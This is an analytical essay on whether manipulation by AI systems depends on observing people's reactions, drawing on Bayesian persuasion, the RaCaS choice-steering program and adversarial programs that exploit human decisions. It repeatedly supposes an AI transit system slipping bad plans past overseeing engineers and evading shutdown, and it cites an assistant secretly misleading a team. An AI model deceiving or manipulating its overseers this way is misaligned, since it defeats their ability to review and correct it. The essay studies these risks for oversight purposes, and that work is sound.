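One older definition seems to give Premise 2 more support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as influence through deception or by playing on a "supposed weakness" of the target. A weakness sounds particular to the target, but it could be one that most people share, and deception doesn't require a weakness of that kind.

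### A claim about strength instead of meaning

A defender of the loop view can accept all of this and still argue that manipulation without feedback, though it may be possible, is usually too weak to worry about. Rosenberg's warnings about conversational agents are also easiest to defend as claims about what makes influence powerful, rather than about what counts as manipulation.

The same philosophical work that undermines the definition also offers some support for this. Susser and colleagues call targeting an "exacerbating condition", because a strategy should work better the more closely it fits a person's particular vulnerabilities. They add that a website with little information about its visitors can gather more as they use it. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a recommender system cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable system that plans over many steps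 could gradually shift what the user does.

None of this is a measurement. Susser and colleagues describe what one should expect, and their claim is mainly about how well an influence fits a person. Facts known in advance can also improve that fit. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that the spread of clickbait and angry posts may be partly due to recommenders exploiting a single click, so some harmful influence might not need many steps.

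If manipulation required feedback by definition, restricting observation would eliminate it, but if feedback only makes manipulation stronger, restricting observation would only reduce it, and the restriction's value would depend on how much. In the earlier illustration, 80% of the transit system's bad plans got through, and an approved plan had only a 53% chance of being good. If cutting off feedback reduced the share of bad plans that got through to 25%, that chance would rise to 78%. Reducing the share only to 75% would achieve very little, raising the chance to 55%.

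### Whether a designer could use any definition

Instead of restricting what a system observes, developers could try to build one whose goals do not include manipulating people. They would then need to specify what counts as manipulation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that they could. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he guesses that manipulation has no "True Name", meaning a precise definition that would hold up when a powerful AI system searches for ways around it.

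Byrnes starts with how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. This treats a person's will as having no causes behind it. But everyone's desires have causes, including their biology, their circumstances and what other people have told them. The better a system can predict how people's desires change, the less sense it will make to the system to distinguish desires that are really theirs from those someone else gave them. Byrnes adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. A system might therefore change people's values gradually while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

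Byrnes considers several possible replacements. One is to penalize an AI system for changing what people want, compared with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want, so the penalty would discourage honest advice. Another is to have the system push people only towards conclusions they would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but does not know how to train a system to have such an abstract goal.

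The proposal closest to restricting observation is a system that provides information without caring what people end up believing or wanting. Byrnes thinks this "has a lot going for it" but rejects it because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands, notice where they are confused, and look for a clearer way to put things. This is a feedback loop aimed at changing someone's mind, and Byrnes believes people will need it if AI systems are to explain new and unintuitive ideas to them.

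A commenter replied that a precise notion of non-manipulation probably exists. The commenter reasoned that a general intelligence has to divide problems into smaller ones, and couldn't finish anything complicated if the parts working on these could overwrite each other's goals. Any capable AI system must therefore contain some solution to the problem, which perhaps people could borrow. The commenter admitted that this argument doesn't identify the solution. Byrnes answered that human minds don't consist of such separate parts. For example, someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't ruin it in a hot dryer, because they still remember that they want to look nice.

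Byrnes is concerned with future AI systems that resemble the human brain, and explicitly declines to comment on language models. Regulators may also need a less precise definition than designers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition would be enough for this. A court can consider a strange case after it happens, but a designer has to give a system instructions that cover cases nobody has thought of.

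If Byrnes is right, restricting observation has an advantage whether or not manipulation requires a loop by definition. Developers can check whether the engineer's reactions reach the transit system without first deciding which uses of them would be manipulative. But the restriction would also limit honest explanation. If the engineer misreads a table of transfer times, a system that receives no information about the mistake cannot correct it.

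## How much observing a person can add, in theory

A small example shows what determines how much strength feedback adds to manipulation. Suppose an AI system is trying to get a weak transit plan approved, and the engineers who might review it come in two equally common types. Some care most about cost and others about passengers' comfort. The system can write three reports, which succeed with these probabilities:

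| Report | Cost-minded engineer | Comfort-minded engineer | Engineer of unknown type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, about savings | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B, about comfort | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| General | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the system knows nothing about the engineer, its best single attempt is the general report, which succeeds with probability 0.6. If it knew the engineer's type, it would succeed with probability 0.8. The difference of 0.2 is the value of observation, meaning the increase in the probability of success when the influencer is allowed to observe the person before or during the attempt.

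Most observations are less reliable than that. A cue that identifies the type correctly 90% of the time raises success to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, a gain of 0.14. A cue that is right only 60% of the time adds nothing, because following it would succeed with probability 0.56, and the system would do better to ignore it and send the general report, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The arithmetic is the same whether the cue is the engineer's reaction to an earlier plan or a line in the staff directory.

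How much observing adds also depends on how good the general report is. If the general report worked with probability 0.78, the 90% cue would add nothing, and even perfect knowledge of the engineer's type would add only 0.02.

Now suppose the system can try twice. If it sends A and then B without seeing the response to A, it fails only when both reports fail, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its probability of success is 0.84, which is higher than for one attempt with the cue. This assumes that the two attempts are independent for an engineer of a given type and that a failure carries no penalty.

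Seeing the engineer reject A would not improve on this plan. The rejection makes it 80% likely that the engineer is comfort-minded, so the best reply is B, which the system would have sent anyway. But if the engineer rejected the general report and gave a reason that revealed their type, the system could follow up with the matching report and succeed with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

In practice, an engineer who catches one misleading report will probably read the next more suspiciously, or switch the system off. If one failure rules out further attempts, the cue is worth 0.14 again. So observation matters most when people differ, no general message works well, and failure has serious consequences for the system, as it does when overseers can shut it down. But training overseers on the same checklist probably makes them more alike, so the system would gain less from telling them apart.

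### When one message suits nearly everyone

The example is generous to observation because the engineers who like report A are exactly those who dislike report B. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, worked out what happens more generally when a company can send everyone the same message or choose a message for each person. With two messages, the average gain from choosing perfectly for each person is

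gain = s × φ(d/s) − d × [1 − Φ(d/s)], where s = σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Here d is the difference between the two messages' average results, σ measures how much people vary in their response to a given message, and ρ is the correlation between a person's responses to the two messages. The function φ gives the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ gives the area under the curve to the left of that point.

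Suppose σ is 10 and the two messages do equally well on average. If people's responses to the two messages are unrelated, personalization gains 5.6. If the correlation is 0.9, meaning that people who respond well to one message mostly respond well to the other, the gain drops to 1.8. If one message is also better by 5 on average, the gain drops to 0.3. People vary just as much in all three cases, so evidence that people differ doesn't by itself show that an influencer needs to know whom it is dealing with.

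Shchetkina and Berman applied several personalization methods to two large experiments with text messages encouraging people to get a flu vaccine. Choosing messages by people's characteristics improved on the best single message by 4% in the experiment at Walmart and by 18% in the one at two American health systems. They attribute most of the difference to how much responses varied in ways the data could predict. The health systems had more information about each person, including past flu vaccinations. Each person received at most one message, so these gains came from facts known in advance rather than from feedback.

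They also found that a larger choice of messages can reduce the gain from personalization, because the best of many messages is harder to beat. An AI system that can draft thousands of reports might find a general one that works nearly as well as anything it could write for a particular engineer.

### One bit of observation

Control theory offers a more general limit on what feedback can add. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system's possible states have probabilities p, its entropy in bits is

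H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before it lands, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. A controller usually wants to bring something into a predictable state, which means removing entropy. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

The left side is the entropy that a controller removes when it observes the system before acting. The right side contains the most entropy it could remove without observing and the mutual information I, which measures how much information the observation gives about the system's state.

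One of their examples amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller cannot observe the switch, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards, whatever the controller does. A controller that observes the switch first gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off, which removes one bit of entropy. But a controller with a button that turned the switch off from either position would not need to observe it, and a general message that works on everyone is like that button.

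*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a fuller treatment of the result, defines the open-loop term as the most uncertainty a controller could remove without observing, across all starting distributions and not just the one it actually faces. The limit of one extra bit of control per bit of observation is measured against that maximum.

Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to hold any of four opinions about a plan. Message A turns the first two opinions into approval and doesn't affect the others, while message B turns only the last two into approval. Without observation, either message reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. If the system first learns which pair includes the reviewer's opinion, it can choose the message that gets approval and reduce the entropy to 0. This one bit of observation lets the system remove 1.5 more bits of entropy. The theorem still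 holds, because message A would remove a whole bit if the reviewer were equally likely to hold either of the first two opinions and couldn't hold the others.

The inequality covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports a similar result for the entropy of physical systems under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) mentions Delvenne and Sandberg's extension from entropy to a broader class of costs.

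None of this limits persuasion directly. A report so bad that every engineer rejects it leaves no uncertainty about the verdict without persuading anyone, and Touchette and Lloyd note that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. How much a bit helps also depends on what the influencer can do with it. The 90% cue always carries about 0.53 bits of information about the engineer's type, but it raises the chance of success by 0.14 when the general report works with probability 0.6 and not at all when that report works with probability 0.78.

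A cruder limit does apply to persuasion. Suppose a system makes one yes-or-no observation, which does not itself affect the reviewer, and then sends one message. The chance that the answer is "yes" and the system then succeeds is at most its chance of success if it sent its "yes" message to everyone, which is at most the success rate of the best general message. The same is true of "no", so the observation can at most double the success rate.

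By the same reasoning, k yes-or-no observations can multiply the success rate by at most 2 to the power k. If the best general trick fools a careful reviewer once in a thousand attempts, one observation raises this to at most twice in a thousand. Ten observations could in principle raise it to certainty, because 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. This somewhat supports the view that long interactions are the main danger for reviewers who are hard to fool.

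### A prosecutor who knows only the judge's rule

Economists have studied how far one person can influence another just by choosing what evidence the other will see. The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). It assumes that the person being persuaded updates their beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule and knows that the persuader has an agenda.

In the main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report everything the investigation finds.

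Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The probability that an implicated defendant is guilty is then 30/60, or exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60. If the investigation implicated any more innocent people, that probability would fall below 50% and the judge would acquit everyone.

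No other investigation could achieve a higher rate. A Bayesian judge's beliefs after the evidence must average to her belief before it, which was 30%. If she convicts in a fraction c of cases, and believes guilt is at least 50% likely in each, her average belief is at least 0.5 × c. That average is 0.3, so c cannot exceed 0.6.

The prosecutor never observes the judge and needs to know only her initial belief and her rule for convicting. The judge isn't deceived, and she gets 70% of verdicts right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

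A transit-planning system that chooses which simulations to run could be in a similar position. If 30% of its plans are good and engineers approve any plan with at least a 50% chance of being good, it could get 60% of its plans approved, and half of the approved plans would be bad. This is a problem for Premise 2 because the system would need to know only the published approval standard, and nothing about the particular engineer.

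Running an extra test is a good defence for the engineer. The prosecutor's evidence leaves the judge exactly undecided, so even a little more information would help her. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor controlling all the evidence.

### Asking is different from observing

Knowing more about the judge becomes useful when judges follow different rules. Suppose half of them convict when guilt is at least 50% likely and the other half only when it is at least 75% likely. If the prosecutor knows which kind of judge is hearing a case, he can get a conviction rate of 60% from the lenient judges and 0.3/0.75 = 40% from the strict ones, for an average of 50%. If he doesn't know, he does best by designing every investigation for a strict judge, which gets him 40% from both kinds, so observing the judge's type raises his average conviction rate by 10 percentage points.

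He might try to get those 10 points by asking each judge how much proof she requires. But a lenient judge has a reason to say 75%, as a strict judge would. He would then give her the better investigation he uses for strict judges, which implicates only 1/7 of innocent defendants, and she would reach the right verdict 90% of the time instead of 70%.

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, proved a general result of this kind. Anything that a persuader can achieve by asking people about their private preferences and tailoring the evidence to their answers, the persuader can also achieve by giving everyone the same evidence. The proof relies on these conditions:

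- The person chooses between two actions, such as approving and rejecting.
- Both sides' payoffs change in a straight line with the unknown fact, such as how good a plan is.
- The person's private preferences are statistically independent of that fact.
- The persuader commits in advance to a rule for disclosing evidence.

In a supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that the equivalence generally fails when there are more than two actions, so asking might help a system whose engineer can approve a plan, reject it or request changes. It can also fail when payoffs aren't linear, but not if the unknown fact has only two possible values, such as guilty and innocent. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) extends the equivalence to people who must make an effort to pay attention, as a busy engineer might.

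Observation can still be useful if the theorem holds. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that a persuader who knew someone's preferences would tailor the evidence to those preferences. Asking people their preferences gains the persuader nothing, because they can choose their answers with the persuader's aims in mind. A cold reader who watches a sitter's eyes doesn't depend on honest answers, because sitters don't choose most of their small reactions. An engineer who comments frankly on a plan, as a helpful reviewer should, also reveals preferences that a more strategic reviewer would hide.

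### What general knowledge is worth

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much a persuader can lose, in the worst case, by not knowing a person's preferences. The persuader is trying to get the person to accept an offer, such as buying a product, whose quality could be in any of n states. The loss, called regret, is the difference between the persuader's chance of success with full knowledge of the person's preferences and the chance without it.

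If the persuader knows nothing about the person's preferences, regret is 0.5 when there are two states and at least 1 − 2/√n in general. With 10,000 states, regret is at least 0.98, so a persuader who fully knows the preferences might almost always succeed where one who doesn't would almost always fail. The proof uses a case in which one very good state is hidden among many terrible ones and the persuader can't tell which is the good one.

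If the persuader knows just the order of the states from worst to best for that person, regret falls to at most 1/e, or about 0.37, however many states there are. The persuader achieves this by setting at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, how good the product must be before recommending it. If someone with full knowledge could succeed 90% of the time, this method would succeed at least 53% of the time.

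For many tasks, that ordering is a concept people generally share. The transit system can rank shorter waits above longer ones without studying an engineer. In these models, such general knowledge rules out the extreme cases in which a persuader is helpless without facts about the individual. But the gap can still be as large as 37 percentage points, so observation can add a lot.

### When the judge makes mistakes or the prosecutor can lie

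The 60% limit on convictions depends on the judge being Bayesian. A judge who took every incriminating finding at face value, forgetting who had chosen the tests, might convict all 100 defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people may not be fully rational.

Smaller mistakes do not necessarily protect the judge. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) considers people who only approximately choose their best action, and people who learn from experience how to respond to a persuader's messages. The persuader can do almost as well against learners as in the standard model, and sometimes much better. A persuader can allow for small mistakes by leaving a safety margin. For example, the prosecutor could design the investigation so that incriminating findings make guilt 55% likely instead of exactly 50%, and would still get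 a conviction rate of about 54.5%.

Mistakes increase the value of observation only if they differ between people. The theory does not establish how often they differ, but experiments comparing fixed and adaptive reward schedules provide some evidence.

The prosecutor's success also depends on commitment, meaning he must report whatever the investigation finds. If he could simply assert guilt, he would do so for every defendant, and the judge would learn nothing from his claims. According to *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024), the judge then ignores him and acquits everyone. The prosecutor's other findings persuade the judge because he must also report the findings that clear 40 of the 70 innocent defendants.

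Full commitment is not always necessary. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor does just as well if he can hide findings but not fake them, as long as the judge knows which investigation he conducted. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds other cases in which the result holds, sometimes even when the persuader may have been unable to run any experiment. This requires that silence lead to the outcome the persuader likes least among those the standard solution produces.

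*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) models a persuader who needs time to produce evidence and cannot fully commit to what comes next. When persuasion takes very little effort, the possible outcomes range from roughly the persuader's ideal to nearly full disclosure of the truth.

The model that best fits the transit system depends on how the city uses it. If the system chooses the simulations and independent software reports the results unaltered, it resembles the prosecutor with commitment. If it writes a summary that nobody can check, a Bayesian engineer who knew that its only goal was approval would ignore the summary, though real engineers might not.

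### Learning from repeated responses

A persuader who doesn't know people's decision rules can try to learn them by watching what people do. In *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), the persuader faces a person in each round whose type is unknown and may change from round to round. Total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

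This regret uses a different benchmark from the one Babichenko and colleagues use in their own work. They explain that research in this framework compares the persuader with the best single policy in hindsight. The persuader uses feedback to learn a policy that works well across the people it meets, rather than to identify the type of the person in front of it, so much of what it learns is general knowledge about people.

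The persuader in that framework still has to know which types are possible and what each wants. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) drops this assumption and the assumption that the persuader knows how likely each state of the world is.

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies how to persuade people who also have a source of information the persuader cannot see. In its example, an online marketplace knows a product's quality and decides what to tell customers, who also read an independent review site. The marketplace sees only whether each customer buys. It first tries different messages to learn how the review site affects customers' decisions, then settles on one policy.

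Its total regret grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the bound on average regret shrinks only in proportion to 1/T^(1/4). Halving that bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. A large marketplace might handle 1,000 purchases in an hour, but an engineer who reviews 20 plans a year would need 50 years to give 1,000 verdicts. A system that observed only approvals and rejections would therefore learn slowly from one overseer by this method.

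The guarantee also assumes that customers choose between two actions, that the review site works the same way throughout, and that the marketplace knows both its own and its customers' payoffs. The marketplace must also see the product's true quality, which is related to the content of the hidden reviews. Vurankaya and Topcu cite a result by Bollini and others that this kind of learning is generally impossible in some closely related games where the learner sees only the other side's actions.

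A persuader might avoid slow and costly experiments on real people by experimenting on a simulation. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) describes a persuader who can simulate how a particular person would respond to various messages before sending a real one. The simulation might be a machine-learning model or a stand-in for market research, such as a focus group. Each simulated response narrows down what the person believes or wants, and a message that fails in the simulation doesn't make the real person suspicious.

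The simulation in this model already contains information about the person, which must have come from somewhere. A model trained only on general human writing could help the transit system find a report that works on most engineers, but the system could not learn from it that this particular engineer never checks the transfer times. If the model also had the engineer's past reviews, the system could simulate many rounds of objections and replies without observing any new responses.

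## Fixed and adaptive reward schedules in experiments on choice

In theory, an influencer's chance of success can depend on observing the person not at all or almost entirely. The Choice Engineering Competition measured how much observation helped in one simple task. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to compete at steering people's choices, using either a plan fixed in advance or a program that reacted to each choice.

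The participants were online workers who chose between two options 100 times, trying to collect as many rewards as possible. After each choice, they found out whether it had earned them one cent, but not whether the other option would have. Unknown to them, a competitor was trying to get them to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The competitor had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so they could not simply put more rewards on the target. Someone with no preference would choose the target 50% of the time.

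Static entries fixed the placement of all 50 rewards before the participant started, so they were open loop. Dynamic entries were closed loop because they placed each trial's rewards after receiving the participant's earlier choices. They had no other information about the participant, so any advantage from observation came from the participant's responses.

### How the winning program worked

The most successful entry was a dynamic program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, the idea came from watching colleagues try static schedules and repeatedly remark that they had figured out the logic. The designers guessed that people like a predictable pattern for its own sake, so they wrote a program that offers people a pattern when they choose the target and takes it away when they choose something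 else.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe how it works:

1. For the first 11 trials, every second choice of the target earns a reward.
2. The gap then grows. Every third choice of the target earns a reward up to trial 25, every fourth up to trial 40 and every fifth up to trial 60. Participants who have worked out one pattern soon have another to discover.
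3. After trial 60, the gap shrinks to every fourth choice, and after trial 80 to every third.
4. If the participant tries the other option, the pattern stops. It starts again only when the participant goes back to choosing the target consistently.
5. After ten choices in a row without a reward, the program makes rewards easier to get.
6. The program puts the other option's rewards on trials when the target has one too, since a participant who expects the target to pay is unlikely to choose anything else. Any rewards left over go at the end.

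The 262 participants who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. This preference cost them money, since those who chose the target 40% to 60% of the time earned 28 rewards on average and the others earned 24.6.

The participants weren't ignoring the evidence, though. The averages that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that a typical participant got about 19 rewards from 70 choices of the target (27%) and 6 or 7 from 30 choices of the other option (21%). RaCaS had arranged the rewards so that people who preferred the target would rarely see what the other option offered. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also controls what the judge sees, but the judge knows this, whereas the participants didn't know that the rewards had been arranged.

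The love of patterns may not explain the result. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues point out that participants may have liked feeling in control or avoided an option whose rewards seemed uncertain.

### What adapting to each choice added

The designers entered two nearly identical versions of RaCaS, which drew 70.4% and 69.2% of choices to the target. They beat the best static schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points, respectively (95% confidence intervals). The midpoints of these intervals imply that the best static schedule drew about 65%. This is consistent with the result for the designers' own best static schedule, which drew about 64% and was not significantly different from the winner of the static track.

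A fixed reward schedule shifted people's choices about 15 percentage points from an even split, and an adaptive one that reacted to every choice shifted them about 20. On this task, roughly three-quarters of the influence was possible without observing anyone.

The remaining 5 points are only a rough measure of the value of observation, because RaCaS and the best static schedule were also based on different ideas about people. A static schedule can contain a regular pattern too, so for a participant who never left the target, the designers could have written out nearly the same sequence of rewards in advance. Adapting helps mainly with people who leave the target, because the program can withhold the pattern until they return. Observation was also not enough to win, since other dynamic entries had as much information about their participants as RaCaS did but influenced them less.

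RaCaS came from a hunch, but *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) concluded that mathematical models of choice were the most successful approach in the competition. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as following recent trends and sticking with the same option. This ranking probably covers only the static track. If so, the best fixed plan and the best adaptive program both relied on knowledge of people in general, the first through a mathematical model and the second through intuition.

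### When the designer is wrong about people

Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein ran simulations to see how much a designer's model matters. Their simulated participant followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a person keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each option is and usually chooses the one with the higher estimate. They tried schedules optimized for this model, schedules optimized for CATIE, and a simple rule that put the target's rewards first and the other option's rewards last. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target.

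| Basis of the schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapted to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| The right model (Q-learning) | 64% | 70% |
| The wrong model (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first | 55% | not tested |

A fixed schedule did 11 points better when it was designed with the right model than with the wrong one. A designer with the wrong model would have done better using the simple rule. The main weakness of open-loop influence is that a fixed plan cannot correct a mistaken assumption once it has started.

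In these simulations, feedback did not make up for a wrong model of the chooser. The adaptive program with the wrong model saw every choice but did no better than the fixed schedule, because it had learned to respond to a different kind of chooser. When the model was right, feedback added 6 points. A program that revised its model as it went along might do better, though 100 choices would give it little to learn from.

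CATIE was the wrong model in the simulations only because Dan and Loewenstein had made the simulated participant a Q-learner. With real people, the schedule based on CATIE beat those based on Q-learning. The organizers released the choices of 400 people who had faced various static schedules, which gave competitors some help in deciding which model to trust. The competitors' general knowledge could therefore come from observing people other than the ones they were going to influence.

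These results give some support to Skladany's proposal to keep data about human weaknesses out of training sets, since a system with a poor model of people would influence them less even if it could observe their responses.

### Programs that practise on a simulated person

The designers of RaCaS had to think of a human weakness and then exploit it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, automated both steps. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from people doing a task under ordinary conditions. Then they trained a second program, which they call an adversary, to steer the simulated person's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

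Training the adversary took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with human participants. The simulated person here began as a model of people in general, unlike the simulation in Harris and colleagues' model of persuasion.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. One was the competition's task, with the same limit of 25 rewards on each option. They trained the simulated person on data that Dan and Loewenstein had published from 484 people. The adversary then got 157 new participants to choose the target in 70% of their choices, almost exactly the rate RaCaS achieved. The adversary started with no information about these participants, but after every trial it received an updated summary of their choices and rewards.

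In simulations, the adversary used some of the same methods as RaCaS. It placed many rewards on the target early on and fewer later, and it used up the other option's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it. It also exploited a habit of alternating. If a simulated person tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other option and getting nothing, the adversary put a reward on the other option for the trial right after such a try, when the person would miss it. A fixed schedule could not time a reward this way, because the timing depends on when that person tries the other option.

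Another task tested whether the adversary could influence participants without any information about how they were responding. On each of 350 trials, participants saw a shape and had to press the space bar, or do nothing if it was a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary controlled when the no-go shapes appeared, but not how many there were.

The 139 participants who faced this adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the no-go shapes appeared at random. The adversary placed more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people tend to make more mistakes, while spreading them out enough that people did not become alert to them. The 23% increase in errors is modest, but it came entirely from general knowledge of people. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test an adaptive version of this adversary, so the experiment cannot show how much observing participants' responses would have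 added.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, especially to people who had invested little, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the method for a benign goal, training an adversary to equalize the two players' earnings, and this adversary reduced the gap between them.

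The investment adversary saw how much the participant invested in each round and adjusted to it. But its broad strategy, generous early and selfish late, does not depend on who the participant is. A fixed series of repayments might have achieved part of the same result, though nobody tested this.

Dezfouli and colleagues also confirmed that having the right model matters. In simulations of the two-option task, an adversary trained against Q-learners steered 58.1% of a simulated human's choices to its target option, and an adversary trained on human data steered 55.2% of a Q-learner's. Each steered more than 73% against the kind of opponent it was trained for. All of these adversaries were adaptive, so the results are further evidence that feedback helps a program little if its model of how people respond is wrong.

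### Detecting a manipulative schedule

If these schedules leave traces in people's behaviour, an outsider might be able to detect them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting a very small neural network to a record of someone's choices. The network shows where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one option and getting nothing.

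In the two-option task, adversarial schedules changed how people responded to unrewarded choices but did not significantly change how they responded to rewarded ones. After unrewarded choices of one option, the settling point moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option again, the probability rose from about 44% to 75%. People had apparently learned to keep choosing an option without a reward, as they would if the gaps between rewards kept growing. George and colleagues suggest that auditors could fit such a network for each user of a system and flag anyone whose preferences had drifted outside the normal range.

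They also found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60. About 36% of participants resisted the influence, and they had been nearly indifferent between the options at the start. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, random error in measuring that starting point would produce part of the correlation. But if the finding holds up, a manipulator with old records of someone's choices could also use them to judge whether that person was worth targeting.

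An audit like this needs a long record of similar choices, which an engineer reviewing transit plans produces more slowly than someone who clicks through an app all day.

### Pictures altered to fool machines

A more extreme test of open-loop influence uses no human responses to design the influence. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a neural network mislabel it, for example by calling an elephant a clock. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people.

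In three of the experiments, with about 390 people in each, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. They had to decide, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. The experimenters had altered one version to make neural networks more likely to classify it as a cat. People chose that version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. No pixel's colour values changed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and in some conditions the limit was 2.

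So a system can find something that influences people without observing a person's response, although the networks had learned from photographs that people took and labelled. The effect is far weaker on people than on networks, which often change their answer completely. It is clearest when people have no good reason to choose either picture. Someone asked to name the animal in a clear photograph would rarely be fooled.

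Agreement between people and networks also needs to be measured carefully. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed an earlier study by Zhou and Firestone, which used images that look like meaningless patterns but that networks label with confidence. In one of the study's experiments, people chose a label for each of 48 images from a list of 48. About 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance, but a person had to match it on only two images to do so. The average person matched it on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance.

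Dujmović and colleagues then had people choose among four labels. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted the image's obvious features, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People had mostly guessed sensibly from colours and shapes.

This criticism came before the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, who used subtler changes to ordinary photographs. They also compared some altered images with versions where the alteration was flipped from left to right, which keeps its size but breaks its relation to the picture. Both choices make guessing from obvious features a less likely explanation for their results. The lesson about experimental design still applies, because an effect of a few points in a forced choice between near-identical pictures is weak evidence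 of how often people would be fooled elsewhere.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the photograph study, has said that targeted manipulation by AI is among his largest fears. In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he imagined video, audio and text aimed at his own brain and based on his history of online interactions. That influence would be based on facts known in advance about him, whereas the study showed everyone the same photographs.

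### How much this resembles reviewing a design

Most differences between these participants and an engineer reviewing a transit plan favour the engineer. The participants were playing for cents. Their two options were equally good, so there was no flaw to find, and nearly everything they learned about the options came from rewards that the schedule controlled. An engineer can check a plan's transfer times or run a separate simulation, and has professional reasons to do so.

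The size of the laboratory effects may also mislead. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average effect of nudges, after correction for publication bias, was only 0.04 standard deviations. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. Getting people to press one of two equivalent buttons 70% of the time doesn't mean a system could get 70% of its bad plans approved.

*Learning to Lie* (2026) tested a situation closer to professional advice. Teams of three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions, and the assistant secretly tried to make the team do badly. It decided how to mislead people by using a model of how their trust in it would change. The assistant harmed the team's decisions whether the model was inspired by existing research or learned from data. But trivia players usually have less chance to check an answer than an engineer has to check a plan.

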